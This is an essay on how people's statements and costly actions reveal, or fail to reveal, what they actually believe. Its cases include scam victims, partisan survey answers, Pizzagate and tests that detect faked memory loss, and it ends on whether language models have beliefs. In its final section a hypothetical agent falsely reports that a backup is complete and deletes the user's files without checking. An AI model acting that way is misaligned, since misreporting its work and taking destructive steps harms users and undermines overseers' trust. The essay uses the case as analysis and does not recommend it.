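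People outside game shows also pay for long shots. Levy (2025), in *Betting on Scams*, retells the story of Eve, who was lonely after her marriage broke down and met "Michael" on a dating app. He said he was a soldier in South Sudan and sent her a picture of a box of gold bars. Eve didn't send the £5,000 he wanted for shipping the gold, but she sent £1,200 towards his journey to join her, as well as other sums. Levy thinks such stories are too implausible for most victims to believe fully, and that they are betting on a fantasy they consider very likely false. On this view, paying is also rewarding in itself, because it lets them go on imagining that someone already loves them.

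Levy argues that a modest credence in Michael's story could not explain Eve's payments, because people act on what they think most likely when the stakes are high. Dana is a counterexample, and so is anyone who insures a house against fire. If Eve thought there was a 10% chance that the money would bring Michael to her, and a life with him was worth more than £12,000 to her, then £1,200 was a reasonable price. She may also have believed his story more strongly than Levy allows. She went to the police when strangers threatened to kill Michael unless she paid about £10,000, and she realised he was a fraud only when the police showed her where his photographs came from.

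### The answer the judges have on file

Unlike Dana, a second invented contestant, Joel, doesn't choose the answer he thinks is most likely to be true. He is certain that God made the Earth about 6,000 years ago. When the host asks how old the Earth is, Joel says 4.5 billion years and wins $10,000. He isn't guessing, because he is almost certain that the judges will mark this answer correct, though he is just as certain that it is false.

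Suppose 95% of contestants who accept mainstream geology would give this answer, and so would 90% of those who reject it but know the standard figure. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so Joel's answer is almost no evidence of what he believes about the Earth's age. If he had said 6,000 years and lost the $10,000, that would have been strong evidence, since hardly anyone who accepted mainstream geology and knew the figure would give that answer.

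*Evolution on TV* (2004), from the anti-evolution newsletter of Science Against Evolution, defends Joel's way of reading such questions. It discusses a contestant on the American quiz show Super Millionaire who was asked when life appeared on Earth. According to the newsletter, the contestant had to guess the results of a survey of scientists, so it didn't matter whether the scientists were right. It compares this to the Newlywed Game, on which husbands had to predict their wives' answers. If both said that his first gift to her was a car, they scored, even if it was really a dozen roses. A reader who agreed could take the prize money without changing any belief about the history of life.

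### Guessing and accepting

If the host next asks Joel whether the dinosaurs died out before the first humans appeared, he can work out the expected answer from the standard dates. He is then using geology as a premise without believing it, which is acceptance. Dana's guess is different because she doesn't reason from the claim that the car is behind B.

L. Jonathan Cohen tied belief to feeling that a claim is true, and acceptance to a policy of reasoning from it. He thought people have more control over acceptance than belief, because they can adopt such a policy but can't simply decide to have the feeling. He also thought that accepting a claim commits people to whatever they can see follows from it, while someone can believe two premises and never come to feel that the conclusion is true.

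A defence lawyer may be convinced that her client is guilty and still act as if he were innocent. She looks for other suspects, questions the witnesses' memories and may work several weekends unpaid. An observer can't infer from this work that she believes he is innocent, because a conscientious lawyer would work just as hard for a client she thought guilty. The observer would learn more about her belief from whether she would lend him her house keys after the trial.

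Michael Bratman argued that what a person accepts, unlike what they believe, can reasonably vary from one context to another at the same time. One of his examples is about planning a large construction project. Suppose a builder expects each of five subcontractors to charge about $90,000, but any of them might charge $100,000. Because running out of money would be disastrous, she plans as if they will all charge the maximum and sets aside $500,000. If a friend offered her a bet on the final bill, she would use her estimate of $450,000. Setting aside the extra $50,000 is a real sacrifice if she has to borrow it, but it is evidence of her caution, not of what she expects to pay.

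### A survey question about human evolution

Many Americans seem to treat scientific questions as Joel does. In 2012, the General Social Survey asked some participants whether it is true or false that "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". It asked others the same question with the words "according to the theory of evolution" in front. The National Science Board reported that 48% answered "true" to the plain version and 72% to the version with the extra words. Similarly, the share answering "true" to a question about whether the universe began with a huge explosion rose from 39% to 60% when the question began "according to astronomers".

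The two groups were random samples, so the difference suggests that at least 24% of Americans would answer "true" to the longer question about evolution but not to the plain one. Most of them presumably know what the theory says and reject it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that the plain question measures religious identity rather than knowledge of science. That could also mean some people answer "false" to express their religious identity, without having thought much about the evidence.

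Suppose a researcher asks the plain question and pays $100 for the correct answer. Many of that 24% would say "true", because they know which answer scientists accept. A researcher who took the paid answers to be the sincere ones would conclude that these people secretly believe in evolution, and would be wrong about people like Joel.

### Paying for political facts

Political scientists have run experiments like this on questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, who often disagree even about recorded facts. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under a Republican president. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. The two groups may have had different beliefs, or some Democrats may have known that unemployment had fallen but said otherwise to avoid giving a Republican credit.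 Researchers call the second possibility expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading.

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested the second explanation in two nationally representative surveys, completed by 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked five questions about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol. In 2004, some participants received $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third of participants received $2 for each, and another third received no payment but read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could. Time limits made it harder to look up the answers.

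The researchers measured bias by comparing errors that flattered the respondent's party with unflattering ones. George W. Bush was president, so an error flattered a Republican's party if it made the economy look better than it was, and a Democrat's party if it made the economy look worse. Across both surveys, 39.6% of unpaid answers from party supporters were flattering errors and 28.1% were unflattering ones, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

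| 2008 survey | No payment or appeal | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that flatter one's party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Errors that don't flatter it | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

These figures leave out participants whose questions mentioned President Bush. Mentioning him appeared to increase the bias. Among these participants, payment and the appeal had about half as much effect, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

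*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) measured the gap between the parties' average answers. In the first experiment, part of a large 2008 election survey, correct answers improved a participant's chance of winning a $200 gift certificate, and the gap shrank by slightly more than half. The second experiment, in 2012, recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them between ten cents and a dollar for each correct answer, which reduced the gap by about 60%. When participants could also earn a smaller sum by answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

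Paying for "don't know" lets an observer pick out people in Dana's position. Suppose a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 33 cents. Someone whose best guess has a credence of 0.28 earns more on average by choosing "don't know", while someone who is 60% sure earns more by answering. The further fall in the gap therefore suggests that many of the partisan answers people gave for money were only guesses.

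### Did payment reveal what people believed?

Bullock and colleagues concluded that the parties' disagreement about facts may be "more illusory than real". The best evidence that cheering happens comes from a study without payments. Shortly after Donald Trump's first inauguration, when his staff were claiming record attendance, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the obviously smaller crowd, compared with about 4% of Democrats. Those Republicans could probably see the difference.

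Few questions have answers that people can check by looking. If partisans know the unemployment rate and conceal it to help their side, payment should turn their flattering errors into correct answers. Payment did roughly that in the two surveys by Prior and colleagues combined, where flattering errors fell by 4.8 points and correct answers rose by 4.2. But the 2008 appeal for accuracy reduced bias without making people noticeably more accurate. Correct answers rose by only 0.3 points, while unflattering errors rose by 3.2. Each of these changes is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about two points, but they suggest that many people who read the appeal didn't know the correct figure and guessed in a different direction.

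Prior and colleagues allow for this. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume that it is high because a Republican is president, and may distrust that shortcut when she tries harder to be accurate. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, also distinguish cheering from answers that people construct on the spot. If the Democrat had no opinion about unemployment until someone asked, she was not reporting a belief she already had, whether or not she was paid.

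A respondent might also answer the way Joel does. A Republican in 2012 might know that the official unemployment rate is about 8% but think the true rate is 15%, because the government doesn't count people who have given up looking for work. He says 15% if nobody pays him, but 8% if he is offered $2 for the right answer. Paying him narrows the gap between the parties' answers, even though his unpaid answer was the sincere one.

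The appeal for accuracy does not rule this out, even though it worked about as well as money without offering a prize. The researchers began the appeal by mentioning the statistics that the government gathers, and said they wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. This showed participants whose figures counted as correct. A better experiment would ask everyone for the official unemployment rate and offer only half of them money for a correct answer. If the payment then had no effect, the earlier payments had probably worked by directing people to the official figure.

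This explanation is plausible for unemployment and even more so for evolution, but hardly anyone has a rival theory about the price of petrol. A mixture of cheering and partisan guessing seems more likely for most of these questions. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) found only limited and ambiguous evidence of insincere answers. They argue that when an experiment changes what partisans say, the original answers were often guesses or ways to justify a loyalty rather than lies.

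### Betting on the future

Later research has found smaller effects. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises Matthew Graham's 2026 reanalysis of 44 studies, which covered 242 questions and included unpaid methods as well as payments. On average, these methods reduced partisan bias by about 25%. The reduction wasn't clearly larger among strong partisans or educated people, who should be more prone to cheering and partisan guessing if the usual explanations are right.

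Paying for correct answers is unsuitable when people disagree about who should judge them. A researcher who paid people for correctly answering whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election would have to rely on the verdict of courts and officials. Someone who thought those officials were part of the fraud could give their verdict for the money without believing it. Researchers can avoid this problem by paying for correct predictions about events that both sides will recognise when they happen. Graham and Yair (2023) offered bets connected with the fraud claims and found very little expressive responding. They concluded that people believe this claim more genuinely than other political falsehoods that researchers have measured. *Telling the truth about believing the lies* (Berinsky, 2017), an earlier study of political rumours, including the one that Obama is a Muslim, also found only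 limited expressive responding.

Graham used predictions again after Trump returned to office in 2025, when Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that more than 2,800 people predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government hadn't yet released. Some could earn a $2 bonus for a correct prediction. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 with it, and the difference between these gaps wasn't statistically significant. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions but gave much the same written reasons as everyone else.

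The simplest explanation is that the two parties really expected different things, though the study can't exclude a small amount of cheering. It also doesn't show how confident anyone was, because a participant who wins only by naming the right figure should name the one she thinks most likely, even if she gives it only a 20% chance.

Researchers can also look for cheering without paying anyone, which avoids the problem of the answer key. Partisans tend to classify opinions they share as facts. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair report four experiments in the United States and Israel on how people distinguish facts from opinions. When people could first say whether they agreed with a statement, their classifications became less partisan but no more accurate. Some had apparently been using the question about facts to express agreement. The topic also matters, since Zilinsky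 and Bisbee (2025) found in daily Gallup surveys that politics affected people's answers about society more than their answers about their own finances. Asking voters about their own finances may therefore reveal more of what they believe about the economy than asking about the economy directly.

### Pizzagate

In 2016 a rumour spread online that senior Democrats were running a child abuse ring from the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a Washington pizza restaurant that in fact had no basement. Levy writes that millions of people said they believed this, but only two or three did anything drastic. The best known is Edgar Maddison Welch, who drove from North Carolina that December with a rifle to free the children he thought were there. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues from cases like this that most people who repeat such rumours don't really believe them. Some people who said they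 believed this one left the restaurant one-star reviews, which would be a strange response if they thought children were held captive there.

Some of the millions may not even have meant what they told pollsters. In a 2020 US government survey, 4% of Americans said they had gargled with or drunk household cleaners to ward off COVID-19. When Leib Litman and colleagues repeated the question with checks for careless and joking answers, almost everyone who reported swallowing cleaner failed the checks, and some also claimed to have died of a heart attack.

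But Mercier's inference has the same weakness as inferring disbelief from someone's failure to invest in a friend's company. Few people would attack a building with a rifle even if they were sure children were inside. They might be frightened, live far away or expect someone better qualified to go. Suppose ten million people professed the rumour and two attempted a rescue. If one true believer in 10,000 would attempt it, there were probably about 20,000 true believers, or 0.2% of those who professed it. If only one in five million would, all ten million may have been sincere. An observer can't tell from the number of attempts which estimate is right.

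Not taking an action is more informative when the action is easier. Suppose that 60% of people who believed the rumour would report it to the police, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Then not reporting it has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.99, or about 0.40, and lowers an observer's credence that a person believes the rumour from 50% to 29%. However, the rumour was about powerful people, and a believer might expect the police to protect them. If only 15% of believers would report it, the observer's credence falls only to 46%.

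Mercier gives a better example. In 1969 a rumour spread in Orléans, France, that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping young women from their shops. Levy recounts that at the rumour's height, people who professed it stopped outside the shops and stared. While there, they could easily have warned a customer or asked after a missing girl. People who thought women were disappearing inside would probably have done more than stare, and Levy is probably right that the crowd was mainly expressing hostility to Jews. But some of them may have thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the story was true, which would be reason enough to keep their daughters away.

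Welch's conduct also doesn't settle how confident he was that the rumour was true. He fired his rifle inside the restaurant, found no captive children and gave himself up, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. He told the police he had come to investigate, and later admitted to a reporter that "the intel on this wasn't 100 percent". His raid is strong evidence that he took the rumour seriously, but a reckless man who badly wanted to save children might have gone to look even if he thought there was only a 30% chance of finding any.

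## The patient who fakes an illness

People who fake an illness need someone to believe them, usually a doctor, an employer or a court, whereas Welch's plan to free children in Washington didn't depend on anyone believing him. Doctors call it malingering when the purpose is an outside reward. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) quotes the American Psychiatric Association's definition, which is deliberately inventing or greatly exaggerating symptoms to gain something such as compensation or drugs, or to escape work, military service or prosecution.

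Suppose Colin gets a concussion when a car hits the van he is driving, and he recovers within a month. He tells everyone he can no longer remember anything new, and he sues the other driver. He gives up a job that pays $40,000 a year, spends most of the day in bed, and sits through brain scans and long afternoons of memory tests. Androvna's will and Nancy's rent money gave an observer a reason to question what each woman said. Colin's sacrifices are consistent with what he says, and he makes them so that people will believe him.

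### What the performance is worth

Suppose that a year of acting ill costs Colin $50,000, counting his wages and the boredom, and that he expects it to raise his chance of a $400,000 settlement from 10% to 50%. If he cares only about expected gain, he should do it, because 0.4 × $400,000 is $160,000. In general, a performance that costs C and raises the chance of a reward S from p₀ to p₁ is worthwhile if

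(p₁ − p₀)S > C.

Any increase of more than 12.5 percentage points is enough for Colin, whether or not he believes he has lost his memory.

The settlement therefore makes his sacrifices weaker evidence of what he believes, just as the founder's contracts for shareholders made buying shares weaker evidence. Suppose that 60% of drivers who believed they had lost their memory would stop work for a year, and that 1% of other drivers would do so if nobody paid compensation. The likelihood ratio is then 60. If the hope of a settlement raises that 1% to 20%, the ratio falls to 3.

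Looking for a larger sacrifice may not help. A settlement often repays lost wages, so Colin may get that money back, and a longer absence from work makes his injury look worse. A driver who really has lost his memory may struggle on at work because he has rent to pay, but Colin can't risk being seen doing that.

*Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* (Sherman, Slick and Iverson, 2020) collects estimates of how many people feign or exaggerate cognitive problems when a psychologist examines them. These range from under 10% of medical patients with no outside incentive to as many as 40% of people with injury or disability claims. We would expect this difference if rewards encourage faking, though the estimates are only as reliable as the methods used to detect it. An observer may also fail to notice the reward. Sweet and colleagues, for example, mention children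 who feign problems to avoid schoolwork or bullies.

### Other patients with the same complaint

Someone with factitious disorder also deliberately fakes or causes symptoms, but does so to become a patient and receive care. Such a person might sit through even more tests than Colin, but the tests are hardly a sacrifice if they enjoy the doctors' attention.

Yogarajah, Teodoro and Agrawal (2026), in *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder*, distinguish both kinds of faking from functional neurological disorder, in which the brain malfunctions without structural damage that directly explains the symptoms. Patients may have seizures, tremor, weakness or trouble remembering that they don't produce on purpose. The symptoms often change with attention. A weak leg may become stronger when the patient is thinking about something else, which doctors call Hoover's sign. Yogarajah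 and colleagues say that this sign can't by itself distinguish functional weakness from feigned weakness, even though it looks like faking to a suspicious observer.

People can also be wrong about how ill they are. Yogarajah and colleagues describe a study in which people with tremor kept a diary of it for five days while wearing a device that measured it. Those with functional tremor overestimated how long they had shaken by 65%, and those with other kinds of tremor by 28%. Yogarajah and colleagues take these errors to be unintentional, though an insurer who compared the diaries with the recordings might have accused both groups of exaggerating.

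| | Does the patient believe the complaint? | Does the patient produce it on purpose? | What the patient wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malingering | No, or not to the extent claimed | Yes | Money, drugs, or escape from a duty or punishment |
| Factitious disorder | Usually not, unless the patient has caused a real illness | Yes | To be a patient and receive care |
| Functional disorder | Yes | No | Usually relief |
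| Mistaken complaint | Yes | No | Usually relief |

Real patients can fit more than one row. A man with a functional tremor may exaggerate it for a court, and Sherman and colleagues allow that people with a genuine disorder can also malinger. Proof that Colin exaggerated would therefore not show that he was well.

### Pretending in order to deceive

Colin is pretending, but so is a child who crawls around miaowing. In *What it is to pretend*, Langland-Hassan looks for what such cases have in common. One example is Adam, an unemployed man who dresses as a security guard to get into a bank vault. Another is Tom Hanks, who pretends to lose his mind in the film *Cast Away* by shouting at a volleyball. The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that pretending required an attempt to deceive, but Langland-Hassan rejects this because people like the child and Hanks pretend without trying to deceive anyone.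 Langland-Hassan roughly defines pretending as trying to make something act like a thing of another kind while believing that it isn't one and won't become one.

So Colin and the actor both disbelieve what they are acting out, but they want different things from their audiences. Hanks succeeds even though everyone knows he is acting, while Colin fails if his doctors find out. Colin also differs from Androvna, who may be pretending to herself without having set out to fool anyone.

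The definition leaves out people who are unsure. Langland-Hassan describes Bill, who doesn't know whether he has to pay a parking meter on Sundays and puts in some coins to be safe. He isn't pretending that the meter needs paying, because he thinks it might. Similarly, suppose a driver suspects that his memory is still unreliable and stays off the road for another month. He isn't malingering, even if he has recovered and receives compensation for that month.

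Austin's example of pretending was a thief who washes someone's windows to see what valuables are inside. Austin pointed out that the thief can be pretending even while he actually washes them. In the same way, Colin really is in bed and has lost his wages. An insurer could confirm all his sacrifices and still know very little about his memory.

### Choosing between two answers

Colin will find it harder to pretend he doesn't know an answer if an examiner asks enough questions. In 1987 Laurence Binder and Loren Pankratz described a 53-year-old woman whose memory complaint they suspected wasn't genuine (recounted in Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2016, *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients*). On each of 100 trials, they showed her either a black pen or a yellow pencil and then asked which it had been. Someone who remembered nothing would have to guess,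 and would be right about 50 times. The woman was right 37 times. Someone guessing would score 37 or lower only about 0.6% of the time.

Psychologists call this a forced-choice test. Suppose Colin sees 50 drawings and then has to pick each one out from a pair, and he gets 15 right. If he were guessing, the probability of exactly k right answers would be C(50, k)/2⁵⁰, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 50. Adding up the probabilities from k = 0 to k = 15 gives

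P(15 or fewer right) ≈ 0.0033,

or about 0.3%. By comparison, guessing gives 20 or fewer right answers about 10% of the time, and 18 or fewer about 3%.

Colin did so much worse than guessing that he must have known some of the right answers and avoided them. For example, he might have recognised 20 drawings, deliberately given the wrong answer for each, and guessed on the other 30. He would then get 15 right on average. Or he might have recognised all 50 and deliberately got a few right to avoid suspicion.

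The 0.3% is the probability that a genuine patient who guessed every answer would score as low as Colin did, not the probability that Colin is honest. To estimate the probability that he is honest, an observer also has to consider how often fakers score that low. If 10% of them do, the likelihood ratio for faking is 0.10/0.0033, or about 30. An observer who was 10% confident that Colin was faking should become 77% confident, and one who started at 40% should end up at 95%. In practice the evidence is stronger, because very few genuine patients remember so little that they would have to guess every answer.

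The calculation assumes that someone without the ability would answer at random. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. The examiner repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials, and someone guessing would get even ten in a row wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But a man who thought that more coins always meant more money would also be wrong every time if the set worth less always had more coins. An examiner can rule this out by varying the number of coins. With a pen and a pencil in random order, it is much harder to think of an honest mistake that would produce so many wrong answers.

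### Why few fakers do worse than chance

Colin could avoid this result by deciding each answer with a mental coin toss. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial proportion of malingerers deliberately answer at random. Someone with no such plan may still give many correct answers to make their forgetfulness believable. When Sherman and colleagues published their first criteria in 1999, they expected a good share of malingerers to score significantly below chance. They now accept that a rule based on such scores misses many malingerers, and perhaps most.

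In experiments, volunteers who fake memory loss tend to score about as well as they would by guessing. Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2024), in *Using behavior and eye-fixations to detect feigned memory impairment*, asked 21 healthy people to fake memory loss on a computer version of the Test of Memory Malingering, a common test with 50 drawings. Their median scores in its three rounds were 25, 28 and 26 out of 50, where guessing would produce about 25. By contrast, 14 people with multiple sclerosis who complained of poor memory had medians of 49, 50 and 50.

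The test looks difficult but is very easy. Most people don't know how well someone with a damaged memory can recognise a picture they saw a few minutes ago, so when they fake memory loss, they do worse than genuine patients. Examiners can therefore set a cut-off far above chance. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* gives the conventional cut-off as 45 out of 50.

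### A trial with brain-injured patients

Liu and colleagues tried a similar test on 150 people in China. In each of its 24 items, the test-taker sees a round black-and-white design for five seconds, waits five seconds, and then chooses between two designs. Forty healthy volunteers did their best, and 40 others pretended to have a brain injury for the sake of compensation. The remaining 70 had severe brain injuries and were being assessed in connection with a lawsuit, compensation or disability. The researchers classified 40 of these patients as genuine and 30 as malingering.

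A score below 18 counted as a fail. With this cut-off, the test identified 28 of the 30 malingering patients (93.3%) and misclassified 2 of the 40 genuine ones (5%). Among the healthy volunteers, 95% of those pretending failed, and none of those who did their best failed.

The malingering patients averaged 11.6 right answers out of 24, about what guessing would give. But they got 7.9 of the 12 easy pairs right and only 3.7 of the 12 hard ones. Across the whole group, that is about 111 right answers to 360 hard questions, where guessing would give about 180. They seem to have missed the hard pairs on purpose because they assumed that a brain-injured person would get them wrong, but genuine patients got 10.8 of the 12 right.

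These results probably make the test look better than it is. The researchers had sorted the patients partly with an older forced-choice test that used numbers instead of designs, and scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.92. Every malingering patient had scored significantly below chance on the older test, and every genuine one had passed it. The trial therefore left out fakers who are careful not to score below chance and genuine patients who find such tests hard.

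Even if the rates are right, the chance that someone who fails the test is malingering depends on how common malingering is among the people tested. The likelihood ratio for these patients is 0.933/0.05, or about 19. If 40% of the people an examiner sees are malingering, about 93% of those who fail will be malingerers. If only 10% are, the figure drops to 67%, and one in three who fail will be genuine patients. Liu and colleagues calculate 78% for the 10% case, but they include the healthy volunteers, none of whom failed while doing their best. The volunteers who were told to pretend were also more like Hanks than Colin, since the researchers knew they were acting. Sweet and colleagues agree with Sherman and colleagues that such simulations aren't enough to validate a test.

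### Where to set the cut-off

An examiner who raises the cut-off identifies more fakers but also accuses more genuine patients. *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity* reports this trade-off for the first round of the Test of Memory Malingering, judged against several other tests of the same kind.

| Score that counts as a fail | Invalid results identified | Valid results wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
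| 45 or less | 63–78% | 10–18% |
| 44 or less | 54–69% | 8–14% |
| 43 or less | 53–67% | 7–13% |
| 42 or less | 49–63% | 3–9% |

Because results were classified as invalid using other tests, the table mainly shows how often the tests agree. It still suggests that a careful cut-off will miss up to half of the people it is meant to find. Examiners usually accept this, and according to Sweet and colleagues, they commonly choose cut-offs that at least 90% of people with significant cognitive problems will pass. But *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* warns that a clinician who misses an invalid score may diagnose an impairment that isn't there and prescribe useless or even harmful treatment.

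No single cut-off suits everyone. *To adjust or not to adjust* compared older Portuguese adults with dementia with people who were feigning, and found that the best cut-offs were 26 in the first round and 32 in the second. An examiner who used the conventional 45 could mistake someone with dementia for a faker. But at 26, a faker who answered at random would have about a one in three chance of passing. In *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, Bigler (2014) regards scores below the cut-off but far above chance as the hardest to interpret.

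### What a failed test leaves open

People fail these tests for reasons other than greed. Bigler discusses a study in which 11% of 507 people with multiple sclerosis failed, though none of the 507 was involved in a lawsuit. When the examiners confronted those who had failed and gave them a second chance, several passed. They were evidently able to do better, but they could have been faking, bored or tired the first time. Yogarajah and colleagues add pain, distress, poor attention and dissociation (a state of altered awareness) to the possible causes.

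Functional disorders make the problem worse, but it isn't clear by how much. *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures*, a 2026 study, found average failure rates of 2–8% in its groups of functional patients, other patients and healthy people, with no significant difference between them. It contrasts these with pooled rates of 16% for clinical patients in general and 33% for people with functional seizures in earlier research. The earlier patients were undergoing clinical evaluations, and some may have had lawsuits or taken medicines that affected their performance.

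A score far below chance is much better evidence of deception. Pankratz and a colleague called it the "smoking gun of intent". A patient could conceivably avoid the right answers without being aware of it, as a functional patient can be unaware that a weak leg has moved. But recognising a drawing and then choosing the other one, dozens of times, looks deliberate, and Sweet and colleagues treat it as wilful. The score doesn't establish the motive, though. The woman with the pen and pencil may have wanted money or may have wanted to be a patient, and Binder and Pankratz titled their report of her case "Neuropsychological evidence of a factitious memory complaint". *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* treats motive as a separate question that examiners should address after establishing feigning.

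Current criteria therefore ask for more than a failed test. Sherman and colleagues require four things before an examiner concludes that someone is malingering:

- There is a clear and substantial outside incentive.
- The examination itself gives evidence of feigning. This can be failure on at least two performance tests with a low combined false-positive rate, one score significantly below chance, exaggerated answers on a symptom questionnaire, or behaviour that plainly contradicts the complaint.
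- The complaint or the test results don't fit the person's records, the normal course of the illness, or the account of a reliable witness with little at stake.
- No other condition, such as moderate to severe dementia, fully explains the behaviour.

The criteria require two failures because an examiner who gives many tests will find some bad results by chance. If nine tests each wrongly failed 10% of genuine patients, and the results were independent, 61% of those patients would fail at least one test and 23% would fail at least two. Results on real tests are not independent, and Sweet and colleagues report that adding more tests raises the false-positive rate only slightly. They also object that the third requirement could be impossible to meet when someone has few records.

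A person can have an incentive to exaggerate an illness without acting on it. Every injured person who sues has a financial reason to seem worse, including those who tell the truth. The criteria make malingering the most likely explanation of someone's behaviour, but the examiner is still inferring what the person wanted.

### Conduct that the patient doesn't know is revealing

Colin stays in bed because he knows what people will conclude from it. If doctors and judges trust sacrifices more than words, he has a reason to make sacrifices, and as more malingerers do so, their conduct becomes harder to distinguish from genuine patients' conduct. He has no such reason to imitate a sign he doesn't know about. Choosing one drawing over another costs no money and takes almost no effort, but its likelihood ratio in Liu and colleagues' trial was about 19, compared with 3 for a year without wages.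 If the true figures were 60% and 10%, the ratio for the drawings would still be 6.

What people do when they think nobody is watching can be informative for the same reason. Sherman and colleagues count it as strong evidence of feigning if someone who believes they are unobserved clearly shows an ability they claim to have lost. Yogarajah and colleagues give the example of a patient who says he can't walk and is then filmed by surveillance playing football. They warn against making much of small differences, because functional symptoms vary from hour to hour. But patients usually know whether they can sometimes walk. A woman who said she had good and bad days hasn't contradicted herself by walking to the shop.

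Unwitting behaviour helps to identify fakers only if genuine patients behave differently. Gomes and colleagues also tracked where people looked before they chose a drawing. In the first round, honest healthy participants spent a median of 43% of their viewing time on the new drawing in each pair, compared with 51% for those who were faking without advice. A cut-off based on this measure flagged 81% of these fakers and only 6.5% of the honest participants. It also flagged six of eight other fakers who had been advised on how to be convincing. But it flagged seven of the 14 people with multiple sclerosis, who were doing their best. A flag would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely for an unadvised faker as for a patient like these (a likelihood ratio of 0.81/0.50). The ordinary score did far better, flagging all eight advised fakers and none of the patients.

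The ordinary score also depends on the examinee not knowing what the test is for, because people who know can pass it. For this reason, Sweet and colleagues want psychologists to keep the test materials and scoring methods from the public. But Liu and colleagues point out that lawyers may brief their clients and that people can read about the tests online. If Colin learns that patients with severe brain injuries get nearly every drawing right, he can score 48 and fake forgetting only on a test that looks just as easy but is hard.

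## The language model whose answers and choices differ

Colin remembers what he has told his doctors and wants them to believe it. An observer can't assume either of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a model gives an AI company a 30% chance of earning $100 billion in 2027. In a separate conversation, it gets the chance to bet on the same question at a market price of 45%, and it bets that the company will succeed. A person who did this would seem confused or dishonest, but the model has no access to its earlier answer and can't collect any winnings.

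A language model produces its answers and its choices by the same process. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of existing writing, and then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. "The chance is 30%" and "My bet is $20 on Yes" are both strings of tokens, so the bet seems to be just another statement.

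Developers connect some language models to software that acts on the models' text, for example by buying shares, sending messages or deleting files. These systems are called agents, and their outputs can do real damage.

### What a model can lose

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model can't receive the money that a bet or a scoring rule promises, and that it might not care about money if it could. But describing a payoff in the prompt, the text that a user or experimenter gives the model, can still change the output. If a prompt says that missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a good model will recommend more tests. The model is then like a student solving an exercise about a gambler. The student's answer may reveal what probability she used, but she has put nothing at risk.

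Training rewards a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This training has normally finished by the time someone offers the model a bet, so the model loses no reward by betting badly. Past rewards help explain why a model answers as it does, but they don't show that it values reward.

An agent's actions have consequences, but mostly for other people. If an agent buys the wrong shares, its user loses the money, just as Juliet's students get the lower marks when she grades unfairly. The closest thing to a loss for the agent is failing at its task. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space without losing any data. The agent reports that the backup is complete and deletes the original files without checking. If it would do this 60% of the time when it believed its report and 3% of the time when it didn't,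 the likelihood ratio is 20. The deletion is then good evidence that the agent believed the backup was complete, whether or not it has anything of its own to lose.

Training can weaken this evidence, just as the hope of a settlement made Colin's sacrifices less informative. If the developers rewarded agents for finishing quickly, the agent might delete the files 30% of the time even when it didn't believe the backup was complete, and the ratio would fall to 2. An observer who doesn't know about the training could easily mistake a deletion made to save time for a sign that the agent believed the backup was complete.

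### Can a language model believe anything?

These figures are evidence of what an agent believes only if it can have beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, extends his dispositional account of belief to machines and argues that the machinery behind the dispositions doesn't matter. He compares belief to extraversion, which is a tendency to act and feel in certain ways, whatever the person's brain is like. By the same reasoning, an alien or a robot with the right dispositions would have beliefs.

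For Schwitzgebel, however, the right dispositions include conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when a claim turns out to be false. He thinks something with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of belief. Since he expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, he proposes the word "belief*" for having the right behavioural dispositions, with or without consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) objects that he gives no argument that including experience explains more than leaving it out. Without that requirement, a language model with added memory and planning could have beliefs.

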